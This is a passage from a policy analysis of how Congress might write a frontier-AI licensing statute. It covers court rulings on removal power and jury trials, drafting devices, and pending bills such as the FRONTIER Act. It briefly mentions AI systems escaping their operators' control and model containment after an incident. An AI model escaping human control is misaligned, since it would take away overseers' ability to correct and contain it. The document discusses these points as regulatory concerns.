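The second arrangement is uncertain because the verdict would block the release before any official had agreed to it. Under a similar-looking FCC rule, the quarterly charge is "deemed approved" after 14 days, but Kagan accepted that rule only because the commission has already checked the estimates and set the charge before that period begins. Congress could not safely rely on her opinion to make an auditor's verdict binding whenever the agency failed to object in time.

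The final say can, however, be a formality. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamps the corporation's estimates. Kagan replied that it does not matter legally how often an agency disagrees with its advisers, as long as their advice cannot take effect without its consent. A small AI agency could therefore adopt nearly every verdict its auditors sent it. That would help supporters who want licensing to start before the government has hired enough experts, but it would do little to reassure anyone who fears that auditors will go easy on the developers who pay them.

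The law on private bodies is less settled than the votes suggest. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubts that the doctrine exists, because she finds no support for it in the Constitution's text. Gorsuch pointed to questions that nobody had properly raised, such as whether the corporation's directors have conflicts of interest that violate due process. An AI company could raise the same question about an auditor that also sold consulting services to the company's competitors.

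A challenger also cannot win by combining a weak objection to the statute's standard with a weak objection to its auditors. The appeals court struck down the phone charge on such a theory, which the Supreme Court then rejected.

### Why an AI commission cannot be independent of the President

Supporters of expert AI licensing have often pictured a body like the FTC. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and its statute allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court upheld that protection, reasoning that the FTC exercised no executive power. Congress later created many similar commissions.

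In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could fire both, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be free to dismiss the officials who use it. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court.

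A licensing commission for AI would set criteria by rule, decide applications and take developers to court for releasing unlicensed models. Under *Slaughter*, the President could therefore remove its members at will, even if Congress gave them fixed terms.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices left Cook in office and found the Federal Reserve's protection constitutional. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept out of the President's control so that politics would not corrupt the currency.

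The exception in *Slaughter* for agencies that influence monetary policy will not help an AI commission in court, because Roberts based it on a particular history that began in the 1790s, and AI regulation has nothing comparable. Supporters of an independent commission could still argue that the public needs to trust decisions about dangerous models as much as decisions about interest rates. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, fairly asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

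Congress has a few partial substitutes. Roberts left room for independent bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. An independent commission could perhaps test every frontier model and publish the results, but a licensing agency under the President would have to decide how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other tools, including Senate confirmation for more officials, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes.

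Voting rules work badly for licensing, because a commission that cannot act cannot grant a license. To protect the minority, a five-member commission with three members from the President's party and two from the other might require four votes for any license. If the President fired the two minority members, the other three could not license anyone, and every new frontier model would stay off the market until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Congress could instead require four votes to refuse a license and let a model through otherwise, but the same firings would then let every model through, however dangerous.

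Congress would gain little by writing protection from removal into the law and hoping it survived. In earlier cases, the Court struck down the unconstitutional protection and left the agency's other powers in place. Members who voted for a powerful agency because it would be independent could end up with one under the President. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether to treat the FTC the same way.

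The position of the agency's technical staff is less clear. The Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency's head from removal, and the Congressional Research Service says the ruling could also affect the civil service. According to the ABA Journal, Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, thinks the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If so, the President could replace the people who run the hacking tests as well as the official who reads the results.

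### More accountability and more room for favoritism

*Slaughter* answers much of the complaint that unaccountable experts would make law. If the agency refuses a popular model or approves one that helps cause a disaster, voters can blame the President, who could have replaced its head. Kavanaugh similarly wrote in the phone case that "unaccountable bureaucrats" is a poor description of officials whom the President supervises. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, highlights Gorsuch's remark that the idea of neutral experts guiding the country soon came to look "quaint".

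Some critics will still object because they want Congress, rather than an elected President, to make the rules. Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but worried that the President can now in effect use the lawmaking and judicial powers that Congress has also given these agencies. He asked whether Congress would have granted so much power if it had known this. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that he wants the Court to respond by developing several other limits, including the nondelegation doctrine. Kavanaugh, by contrast, now has less reason to want a stricter delegation test for independent agencies. In the phone case, he had suggested either applying such a test or letting the President remove the agencies' heads, and the Court has now allowed removal.

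The same ruling makes the favoritism problem worse. In the earlier example, Birch's model was as safe as Alder's, but Birch was suing the Pentagon. An agency head with a protected term could have licensed both companies after a month and kept the job. Now the President can fire the head for treating Birch fairly and need not give a reason. Birch could still sue, but the next applicant would face an agency head who knew the previous head had been fired.

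The Court recognized this pressure in *Cook*. Roberts wrote that if any perceived misstep could become a pretext for removal, a Federal Reserve governor would know it and that would affect the governor's votes. An official deciding on an AI license would presumably feel the same pressure. In *Slaughter*, however, the Court treated such responsiveness to the President as a constitutional requirement.

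Roberts also denied that independence had ever delivered "a promised land of technocratic governance". He argued that officials who do not fear the President often become more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch gave the example of William Humphrey, whose firing led to the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who seems to have owed his seat on the FTC largely to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close ties to lumber companies that had received bad publicity from one of the commission's investigations. The example shows that a protected official can still be partisan, but not that an official whom the President can fire at any time would be less so. Sotomayor thought the country would lose decisions based on nonpartisan expertise.

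Developers can also expect policy to change more often. Staggered seven-year terms meant that a new President usually had to wait to replace a whole commission. Now a President can remove every member on the first day, though the Senate must confirm their successors. Gibson Dunn expects more volatility between administrations.

### Fining a developer and refusing a license

The agency would also need to punish developers who ignore it. The Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that this violated the accused's right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves that right in many civil cases.

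Two years later the Court explained how an agency can still issue fines. The FCC had ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay penalties without a jury trial. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the FCC's procedure by a vote of 8 to 1, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) recounts. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* attributes the result partly to the companies' explicit statutory right to a jury trial before anyone could make them pay. An agency may decide that a company broke the law and name a sum, but the company owes nothing until the government proves its case from the beginning to a jury.

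An AI agency could use the same method. It might find that a developer released an unlicensed model and assess a penalty of $50 million. If the developer refused to pay, the government would have to sue and persuade a jury, which would not have to accept the agency's findings. The jury might have to decide, for example, how much computation the developer used. Many companies would probably pay to avoid the publicity of a trial. Thomas, the lone dissenter, warned that paying can be risky. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), he thought the majority was punishing the two companies for obeying orders they had believed in good faith to be compulsory. The Court did not decide whether they could get their money back.

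*Jarkesy* probably does not entitle a developer to a jury trial when the agency refuses a license. A refusal is not a fine for past conduct, and deciding whether to permit a future activity is ordinary administrative work. The developer would get only the usual review by a judge.

The refusal may cost the developer far more than the $50 million fine. If each month off the market costs $200 million, a six-month delay costs $1.2 billion, or 24 times as much. An agency that wanted to avoid juries would therefore have a reason to punish developers through their licenses, for example by suspending a license over a late incident report instead of seeking a fine. A developer could respond that a suspension imposed to punish is also a penalty. That argument is stronger when the agency suspends a license for past misconduct than when it acts because the model has become dangerous, but *Jarkesy* itself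 concerned only monetary penalties.

### The separate free-speech argument

Some opponents also argue that requiring a license to publish a model is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts are very suspicious of such bans under the First Amendment. The argument depends on whether a model's code, weights or answers count as speech, which courts have not settled. If it succeeded, a license requirement could be unconstitutional even if Congress wrote every detail itself, a removable official applied it and a jury decided every fine.

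## Ways of writing agency authority that courts will honor

Congress cannot avoid these constitutional limits through careful drafting, but within them the wording of the statute will largely decide how often the agency wins in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to leave the definition of AI terms to an agency if the statute expressly directs the agency to write it. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) makes drafting sound harder than it is by saying that Congress can no longer leave these definitions to agencies.

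Suppose the first draft of a licensing bill has one operative sentence:

> The agency shall ensure that AI is safe.

A developer that the agency kept off the market could challenge the agency's authority under this sentence on three grounds. The sentence does not mention licenses, so the major questions doctrine would probably defeat a license requirement. It leaves "AI" and "safe" undefined, so a judge would choose their meaning. It also gives so little guidance about how much safety to require that a nondelegation challenge would be stronger than most. Drafters can answer each challenge by adding words, but the additions have drawbacks.

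### Plain words about refusing a license

> No one may release a frontier model without a license from the agency. The agency may refuse or suspend a license, or attach conditions to it, to prevent catastrophic harm.

A statute that expressly lets the agency license models defeats the argument that Congress never authorized licensing. The statute also needs to expressly let the agency suspend licenses and attach conditions to them, because a judge might otherwise decide that the agency's power ends once a model is on sale.

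The main drawback of precise wording is political, because vague wording wins votes, as two former senators say in a Bipartisan Policy Center report that accompanied Schwartz's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025). A senator who would vote for a bill that calls for safe AI may not vote for one that explicitly lets an agency keep a popular product off the market.

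Critics of agency power consider this a benefit. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule* calls the decision a "democratic and constitutional corrective" because it pushes Congress to be specific and take responsibility for the result. If a licensing bill loses votes when its sponsors say plainly what it does, the critics would say the country has not agreed to licensing.

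### Listed terms for the agency to define

> "Catastrophic harm" means an attack on critical infrastructure, or an attack using a biological or chemical weapon, that kills at least 100 people or causes at least $500 million in damage. The agency shall define "training", "release" and "substantial modification" by rule.

The first sentence answers the nondelegation challenge by stating which harms the agency exists to prevent. The second protects the agency's definitions under *Loper Bright*. A dispute over electric motors shows what can happen without such a clause. In 2010 the Energy Department set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," including those of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The department won under *Chevron* because the statute was ambiguous. The Institute for Law & AI's paper points out that the statute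 never expressly told the department to define the term, so today a judge would choose the better definition.

Listing the terms an agency may define can also hurt the agency, because a judge may infer that Congress kept the unlisted terms for itself and the courts. Drafters could protect the agency by adding "catastrophic harm" to the list, but the objection to unelected lawmakers is strongest when officials choose the law's aims, as they would be doing here.

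Congress can also settle some definitions itself. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Rowan, the company that fine-tuned a model for medical billing with 10^22 operations, could have told without a lawyer that its version was not a new covered model. The same would have been true of a version whose safeguards someone had trained away with that little computation.

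### A number that the agency may adjust

> A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency may change this number by rule so that the definition continues to cover models able to cause catastrophic harm, but may not set the number below 10^25.

The second sentence lets the agency make changes without asking Congress each time, so a developer could no longer argue that only Congress may lower the threshold. The minimum of 10^25 keeps the agency from extending licensing to thousands of small companies, which reassures a court. Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

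Critics would want the minimum, but it could soon be too high. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, the computation needed to train a model with a given dangerous ability falls to a tenth in a little over two years. A developer could then build that model with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the agency would have no power to act.

The number may also measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers became faster, until the measure was obsolete and the controls were ineffective for several years. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect similar trouble with training compute. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations but beat many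 frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models like it also improve with more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. This test would avoid many arguments about what counts as training, and it would please critics who worry about start-ups. But it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

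### Findings by Congress

The bill could begin with findings that frontier models may help people carry out catastrophic attacks, that testing after release would come too late, and that requiring licenses is a decision of great economic and political significance. These findings would make it hard to argue that Congress had not noticed how much power it was granting. They would also help a judge decide what conditions Congress had in mind, and strengthen the government's defense against a free-speech challenge.

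Findings can narrow a power as well as support it. If they discuss only attacks by people, a developer could cite them against a license condition meant to stop an AI system from escaping its operator's control. They can also be hard to find after enactment, because the office that compiles the US Code often removes findings and purposes or makes them less prominent. The Bipartisan Policy Center wants Congress to have them printed in the Code's main text.

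Skeptics have good reason to give congressional findings little weight. Findings show that Congress believes a danger exists, but they don't specify how much of it the agency should tolerate, which is the choice critics most want Congress to make.

### Deadlines

> The agency shall issue its first rules within 18 months and decide each application within 60 days.

The APA already requires decisions within a reasonable time, but a fixed date spares a developer from having to argue over what is reasonable. Even so, a missed deadline gives the developer only a weak remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* explains that some courts must order an agency to act once it misses a statutory deadline, while others treat the deadline as one factor among several. A rule issued late is still valid, so a court can do little more than set another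 deadline.

Deadlines also make mistakes more likely. An agency with 28 testers and five applications might meet its 60-day deadline by running too few tests, then lose in court because it ignored the developer's evidence.

Libertarians would probably prefer that applications be approved automatically if the agency misses its deadline. That would stop the agency from refusing applications by delaying them, but an understaffed agency would have to approve models it had never examined.

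### Default rules if the agency fails

A statutory hammer is a default rule that Congress writes into a law to take effect if the agency misses its deadline. Drafters can also make it take effect if a court strikes down the agency's rule. Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that hammers change companies' reasons for suing. A company that defeats a rule usually returns to having no rule, so it has little to lose by suing. If a hammer would take effect instead, the company has to consider whether it would prefer the default to the agency's rule.

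Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act set strict standards for checking that mortgage borrowers could repay. These standards would take effect automatically unless a new consumer bureau issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders responded by giving the bureau detailed evidence, and it adjusted its limits on fees for small loans. Nobody sued, and the industry later urged the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

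For debit cards, the act required only that the fees merchants pay be "reasonable and proportional" to cost. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction but settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Merchants who wanted a lower cap sued and lost. Other merchants sued years later in the *Corner Post* case, and in 2025 a judge in North Dakota struck down the rule. That decision was on appeal when Lipton wrote.

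The comparison is suggestive, but Lipton probably expects too much from hammers, because a hammer discourages lawsuits only from the side that dislikes the default. If Congress had set a default cap of 10 cents, as Lipton imagines, banks would have had less reason to attack the 21-cent rule, but merchants would have had more, because winning would have lowered the cap to 10 cents.

A ban on unlicensed releases from the first day would be a harsh default, since, as under the REINS Act, a missing rule could stop every release. If the ban starts only once the rules take effect, developers gain by keeping the rules tied up in court. Congress could choose something in between:

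> Until the agency's rules take effect, or if a court sets them aside, a developer may release a frontier model 120 days after giving the agency access to test it, unless the agency finds that the release would probably lead to catastrophic harm.

Suppose the agency's rules let a developer release a safe model after 60 days, and each month of delay costs the developer $200 million. The wait then costs about $400 million per model. If defeating the rules eliminated the wait, the developer would save that amount. Under the hammer, defeating them would instead extend the wait to 120 days and cost the developer about another $400 million.

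A critic could fairly call this a penalty for challenging an unlawful rule. But hammers also address the objection that unelected officials make the law, because members of Congress vote for the default themselves. That makes hammers hard to pass, since, as Lipton acknowledges, agreeing on a strong default is harder than leaving the details to an agency.

### Severability and exclusive procedures

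A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. In a 2020 case about robocalls, Justice Kavanaugh wrote for three justices that courts should normally follow such clauses. In a law creating an AI agency, the clause would let licensing continue even if a court found another provision, such as fixed terms for commissioners, unconstitutional.

The remaining law might be one that Congress would never have passed. Critics might therefore want the opposite clause, which would end the power to refuse licenses if a court struck down the limits on that power. That would protect the original bargain, but one successful lawsuit could then end licensing.

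The 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows why the bill should also limit what officials can do under other laws:

> The agency may not consider a developer's political views or its disputes with the government. No federal official may use another law to stop the release of a model in the United States because of a danger this Act covers.

The first sentence would help Birch, the company suing the Pentagon, challenge an unfair refusal. The second would close the export-control route. Critics of agency power would probably like this device best.

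An exclusivity clause could also slow the government's response in an emergency, or lead to disputes over whether a medical regulator was acting on a danger the act covered. Congress could let other officials impose a 14-day emergency suspension that only a judge could extend. No exclusivity clause would stop a White House official from asking a company for a favor, as happened with GPT-5.6, though Congress could require officials to publish such requests.

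### Expiry dates

> The power to require licenses ends six years after this Act becomes law. Each license lasts two years.

An expiry date for the agency's power addresses the worry that officials will stretch an old statute to cover something new. If Congress renews the law in 2033, it can update the definitions and give the agency fresh authority. The date also addresses Bakst's complaint about the veto, because Congress could take the power back by letting it expire.

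However, Congress often fails to renew laws it supports. It has not comprehensively reauthorized the State Department for more than two decades. The department survives because a lapsed authorization does not abolish it, but under this clause a lapse would end the licensing power.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends that individual licenses lapse too, so that developers do not acquire a permanent entitlement. It relies on a case in which the Supreme Court held that a professor hired by a public university for one year had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew the contract. Expiry is therefore convenient for the agency, but an official who wanted to punish Birch could wait for its license to run out, so the bill would need to require reasons for refusing a renewal. Expiry also does little for open-weight models, since people who have downloaded one can keep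 using it.

### Instructions to courts

Congress could tell judges to apply Chevron deference to this one statute, and the agency would then probably win its dispute with Rowan. Some Democrats have reintroduced a bill to restore Chevron deference generally.

The instruction might cause more litigation than it prevented, because developers would raise Justice Thomas's constitutional objection in their first lawsuit. Judges could still apply the major questions doctrine. Expressly authorizing the agency to define listed terms achieves much of the same result with less legal risk.

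More modest instructions are safer. Congress could have judges uphold technical findings that rest on substantial evidence, send every challenge to one appeals court, and require lawsuits within 60 days of a new rule. The 60-day limit would give developers certainty sooner, but it would end the late direct challenges that *Corner Post* allows start-ups to bring. The Bipartisan Policy Center also suggests that statutes include default principles of interpretation. Many states have general guidelines like these, though it is unsettled how far Congress could impose them across all federal statutes.

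### Exempting licensing from ordinary procedure

Mark and Scher's most controversial proposal is to exempt AI licensing from notice-and-comment rulemaking, White House review of important rules, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information. They think an agency using the normal process would always be behind. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both take seriously the danger that very capable AI will escape human control.

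On their timetable, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment often takes 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. That is 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. At the rate assumed earlier, the training needed for a dangerous ability would fall by half in that time. Getting approval to send developers a new set of questions can take even longer, since the steps Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days.

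The critics would see officials making binding rules before anyone outside the government had read them. But Mark and Scher would keep some safeguards. They agree that no existing agency has the power to license models and that Congress must grant it explicitly. Assuming that the First Amendment protects models, they also want clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. A developer would therefore have much more protection than Anthropic had under the export law.

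Some of the three exemptions are more objectionable than others. Few people would think that approving questionnaires faster threatens liberty. Skipping White House review would remove an outside check on a rule's costs, but a President who can fire the agency's head could still demand a say in the rule.

Skipping public comment is harder to defend. Developers might be the first to notice that a new definition of "training" covered every model that keeps learning after release. The agency would also lose a chance to answer objections before they reached a judge. And clear standards are less useful to a developer if the agency can change them overnight.

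The APA already lets agencies skip advance comment for good cause. Courts accepted that justification for a 2003 rule on pilots who posed a security risk, but a judge rejected it for the pandemic mask rule on public transportation. Congress could make the exception more predictable for the AI agency by letting an urgent rule take effect at once and lapse after 180 days unless the agency had taken and answered comments. That would provide most of the speed Mark and Scher want, and officials could not avoid criticism for more than six months.

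### Who would write the statute

A bill this detailed needs good drafters, and Congress has lost drafting capacity. House committee staff positions fell 44% after 1990. In recent years, requests to the House's legislative drafting office rose 76% while its number of attorneys rose only 24%, so each attorney had about 42% more requests, and the attorneys' average experience fell 23%. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though the Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019. Schwartz, a former Democratic representative from Pennsylvania, asked the Senate to spend more on committee staff and drafters.

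Supporters of licensing can cite these figures as a reason to leave technical choices to an agency. Critics can answer that if Congress can't define a frontier model, it is poorly equipped to supervise the officials who do. AI companies have the experts Congress lacks and would gladly help write the definitions, so regulatory capture could start before the agency exists.

### Protection in court and room to adapt

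Even skilled drafters could not both protect the agency from lawsuits and prepare it for every future development. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes a scenario in which, ten years after a licensing law passes, developers learn to build highly capable systems with very little training computation. The 10^25 minimum in the redraft above would exclude those systems from the agency's authority. If Congress had instead let the agency define "frontier model" however it liked, the agency could try to include them, but a court might doubt that Congress had clearly authorized the expansion.

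In *Legislating for the Future*, Gould and Van Loo (2025) favor broad powers with explicit discretion to deal with threats that Congress did not foresee. To protect against capture, they would also set minimum standards that an agency could raise but not lower. Congress could limit the discretion by letting the agency require licenses for a new kind of system for one year, after which a new law would be needed. The agency would first have to publish evidence that the system could cause catastrophic harm. The time limit would make courts more likely to uphold the clause. But if Congress had not acted by the end of the year, developers could release these systems without a license.

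## What the licensing proposals delegate, clause by clause

Members of Congress have adopted some of these drafting devices and ignored others. More fundamentally, some of their bills would forbid a company to release a model until an official agrees, while others would let the company release it unless an official stops it.

### A permit for every stage

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted the most ambitious proposals. Its model acts of 2024 and 2025 would have required separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Such explicit wording would help the agency in court. Without the hardware permit, for example, a judge might doubt that an agency of AI testers has the authority to regulate data centers.

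Because a project would need four permits, officials would also have four chances to refuse it. If a safe project had a 95% chance of getting each permit, and each decision were independent, it would have about an 81% chance of getting all four. Neil Chilson called the 2024 version the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career.

Officials would have scored applications partly on the applicant's reputation. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes its catastrophic risks seriously, argued over how much discretion this gave officials. Reputation is useful evidence, since a company that hid a serious accident last year deserves closer scrutiny than one that reported it promptly. But officials would also have to decide whose opinion of the company counts. If they disliked Birch, the company suing the Pentagon, they could mark it down as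 uncooperative, and nobody could prove them wrong by measurement. Start-ups would also be at a disadvantage, because they have had no time to build a reputation.

Congress could keep most of the useful information by scoring an applicant's record instead, using facts a judge could check, such as how often it had reported incidents late or misled a regulator.

### Asking first or stopping later

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on December 19, 2024. The Senate text lists a Republican, two Democrats and an independent as cosponsors. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review developers' safeguards before they deployed a frontier model. It expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

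Later proposals divide according to what happens if officials do nothing.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What the power covers | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model acts (2024, 2025) | A new AI agency | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | The developer must wait |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The Energy Department | Testing before deployment | The developer must wait for the tests |
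| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of advanced models | The developer must wait |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The Commerce Secretary | Frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can go ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | The Homeland Security Secretary | Systems that can cause catastrophic harm | The developer can go ahead |
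| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger | The developer can go ahead |

The Ban Superintelligence Act, another 2026 bill, belongs in neither group. Under a flat ban, officials have no permission to grant, so they cannot trade it for favors. But the ban depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would ultimately decide what that definition means unless Congress expressly let an agency decide.

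### Whether the Energy Department could refuse a model

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the hardest to classify, though its approval process sounds like a license. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would keep an advanced system out of commerce until the system meets safety criteria. The Energy Department's testers would examine the training data and model weights, among other things, and attack the model to look for weaknesses.

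Other parts of the bill suggest that it would not create a license. The stated purposes of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* are to give Congress the data and lessons it needs for federal oversight. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and under the Senate version that plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". A developer whose model did badly could argue that Congress would not have asked for advice on licensing if it had already created a license.

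The department could answer that safety criteria are pointless if a model that fails them can go on sale. That argument might well succeed on an ordinary reading of the statute, but it would be less likely to satisfy Justice Gorsuch, who wants clear statutory language before an agency exercises extraordinary power. If the sponsors want the department to be able to refuse a model, they could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

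*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the bill for requiring the permanent plan within 360 days. It also welcomes the bill's inclusion of nationalization as a possible way to prevent or manage superintelligence. Libertarians would find few ideas in AI policy more alarming. But the department could only propose nationalization, and Congress would have to vote for it, so Congress would keep the most drastic decision in the bill, as critics of delegation want.

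### MONITOR and SAFE AI

The MONITOR Act clearly requires permission before release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, under which officials have delayed releases without a licensing statute. Under the Act, a company in OpenAI's position in June would at least know which law required it to wait, but it could no longer choose to release the model without permission.

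Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had argued that Congress failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He liked the industry's suggestion of putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but wanted a law that would bind every company. This is a good reply to people who would rely on self-policing, but it does not address Castro's objection about delay or Loesel's about favoritism. Both objections depend on how long officials can keep a developer waiting and what they can ask for in the meantime.

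The SAFE AI Act relies less on a single decision before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could learn things that an outside laboratory would not, which partly answers the argument that officials know too little. But they might also come to share the outlook of the engineers they work beside. The liability provision should appeal to free-market critics like Lyons, who would rather have courts than regulators discipline developers.

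They would probably object far more to another provision, which would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. An official with that power could set the pace of an entire technology. Congress would be granting the power in plain words, so the major questions doctrine would be a weak defense for developers. Developers would have a better argument under the nondelegation doctrine if Congress gave no guidance about how much growth is too much. Capability is also hard to measure, because a model can improve greatly at mathematics and hardly at all at biology.

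Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. By then, at the rate assumed earlier, training a model with a given dangerous ability would take about a fifth as much computation.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the three sponsors, defended the plan by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". She described the power to stop models as a targeted one for serious and immediate dangers. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill would give companies clear rules, have outsiders check their work, and leave room for states to set their own safeguards. Conservatives who care about federalism may like the room left for states, even if they dislike the new federal regulator.

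### What the FRONTIER Act lets officials define

The July FRONTIER Act specifies in the most detail what officials could and could not decide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for the committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

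The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an admiring review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors turned the core of that 269-page draft into a bill in only seven weeks. The haste shows in the rulemaking section, which refers to the definitions by letter although they are numbered, so the reader has to convert each letter to a number to find the right one. A court would probably overlook the mistake.

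A frontier model, under this text, is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on companies that also pass two financial tests:

| Type of developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
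| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed auditor for continuing assessments |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules through notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, with no mention of Senate confirmation. That may trouble people who worry about unelected lawmakers, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

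The bill delegates authority to the Under Secretary on several points. The Under Secretary must set criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", so a court should respect reasonable criteria, as it would in the dispute with Maple described earlier. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to fill gaps and no specific power to define "trained". A judge would therefore have to decide whether computation used to generate synthetic text counts toward the threshold.

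Rowan, the company that fine-tuned a licensed model for medical billing, would face a clearer rule than under the imaginary statute. The definition adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Rowan's copy therefore counts as a frontier model, even though Rowan did very little of the training. Rowan could argue that "the developer" must mean whoever did the original training, but the agency would probably win. Rowan is too small to be required to hire an auditor, but it would have to publish a report on its billing tool, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Critics who say that rules for large companies burden small ones could cite this as an example.

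The sponsors did more to prevent officials from extending the law to smaller models. The Under Secretary may increase the threshold of 10^26 operations but may not lower it. Every two years this official would have to consider whether an increase was justified, choosing the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not. If dangerous models come to need fewer operations to train, meeting that criterion would require a lower threshold, which the bill forbids. Libertarians might favor this limit, but people worried about small, dangerous models would oppose it.

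### Auditors who cannot block a release

The July bill's licensing regime applies to auditors. The Under Secretary would license independent verification organizations, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

If the answer is no, the auditor recommends changes, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The violations that carry penalties include failing to hire an auditor, denying it access and failing to respond to its report, but not declining to carry out a recommendation. If the auditor thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to act. This keeps the decision with an official, as the constitutional limits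 on private bodies require. It also lets a developer keep selling a model that its auditor thinks does more harm than good, so long as nobody finds an imminent catastrophe.

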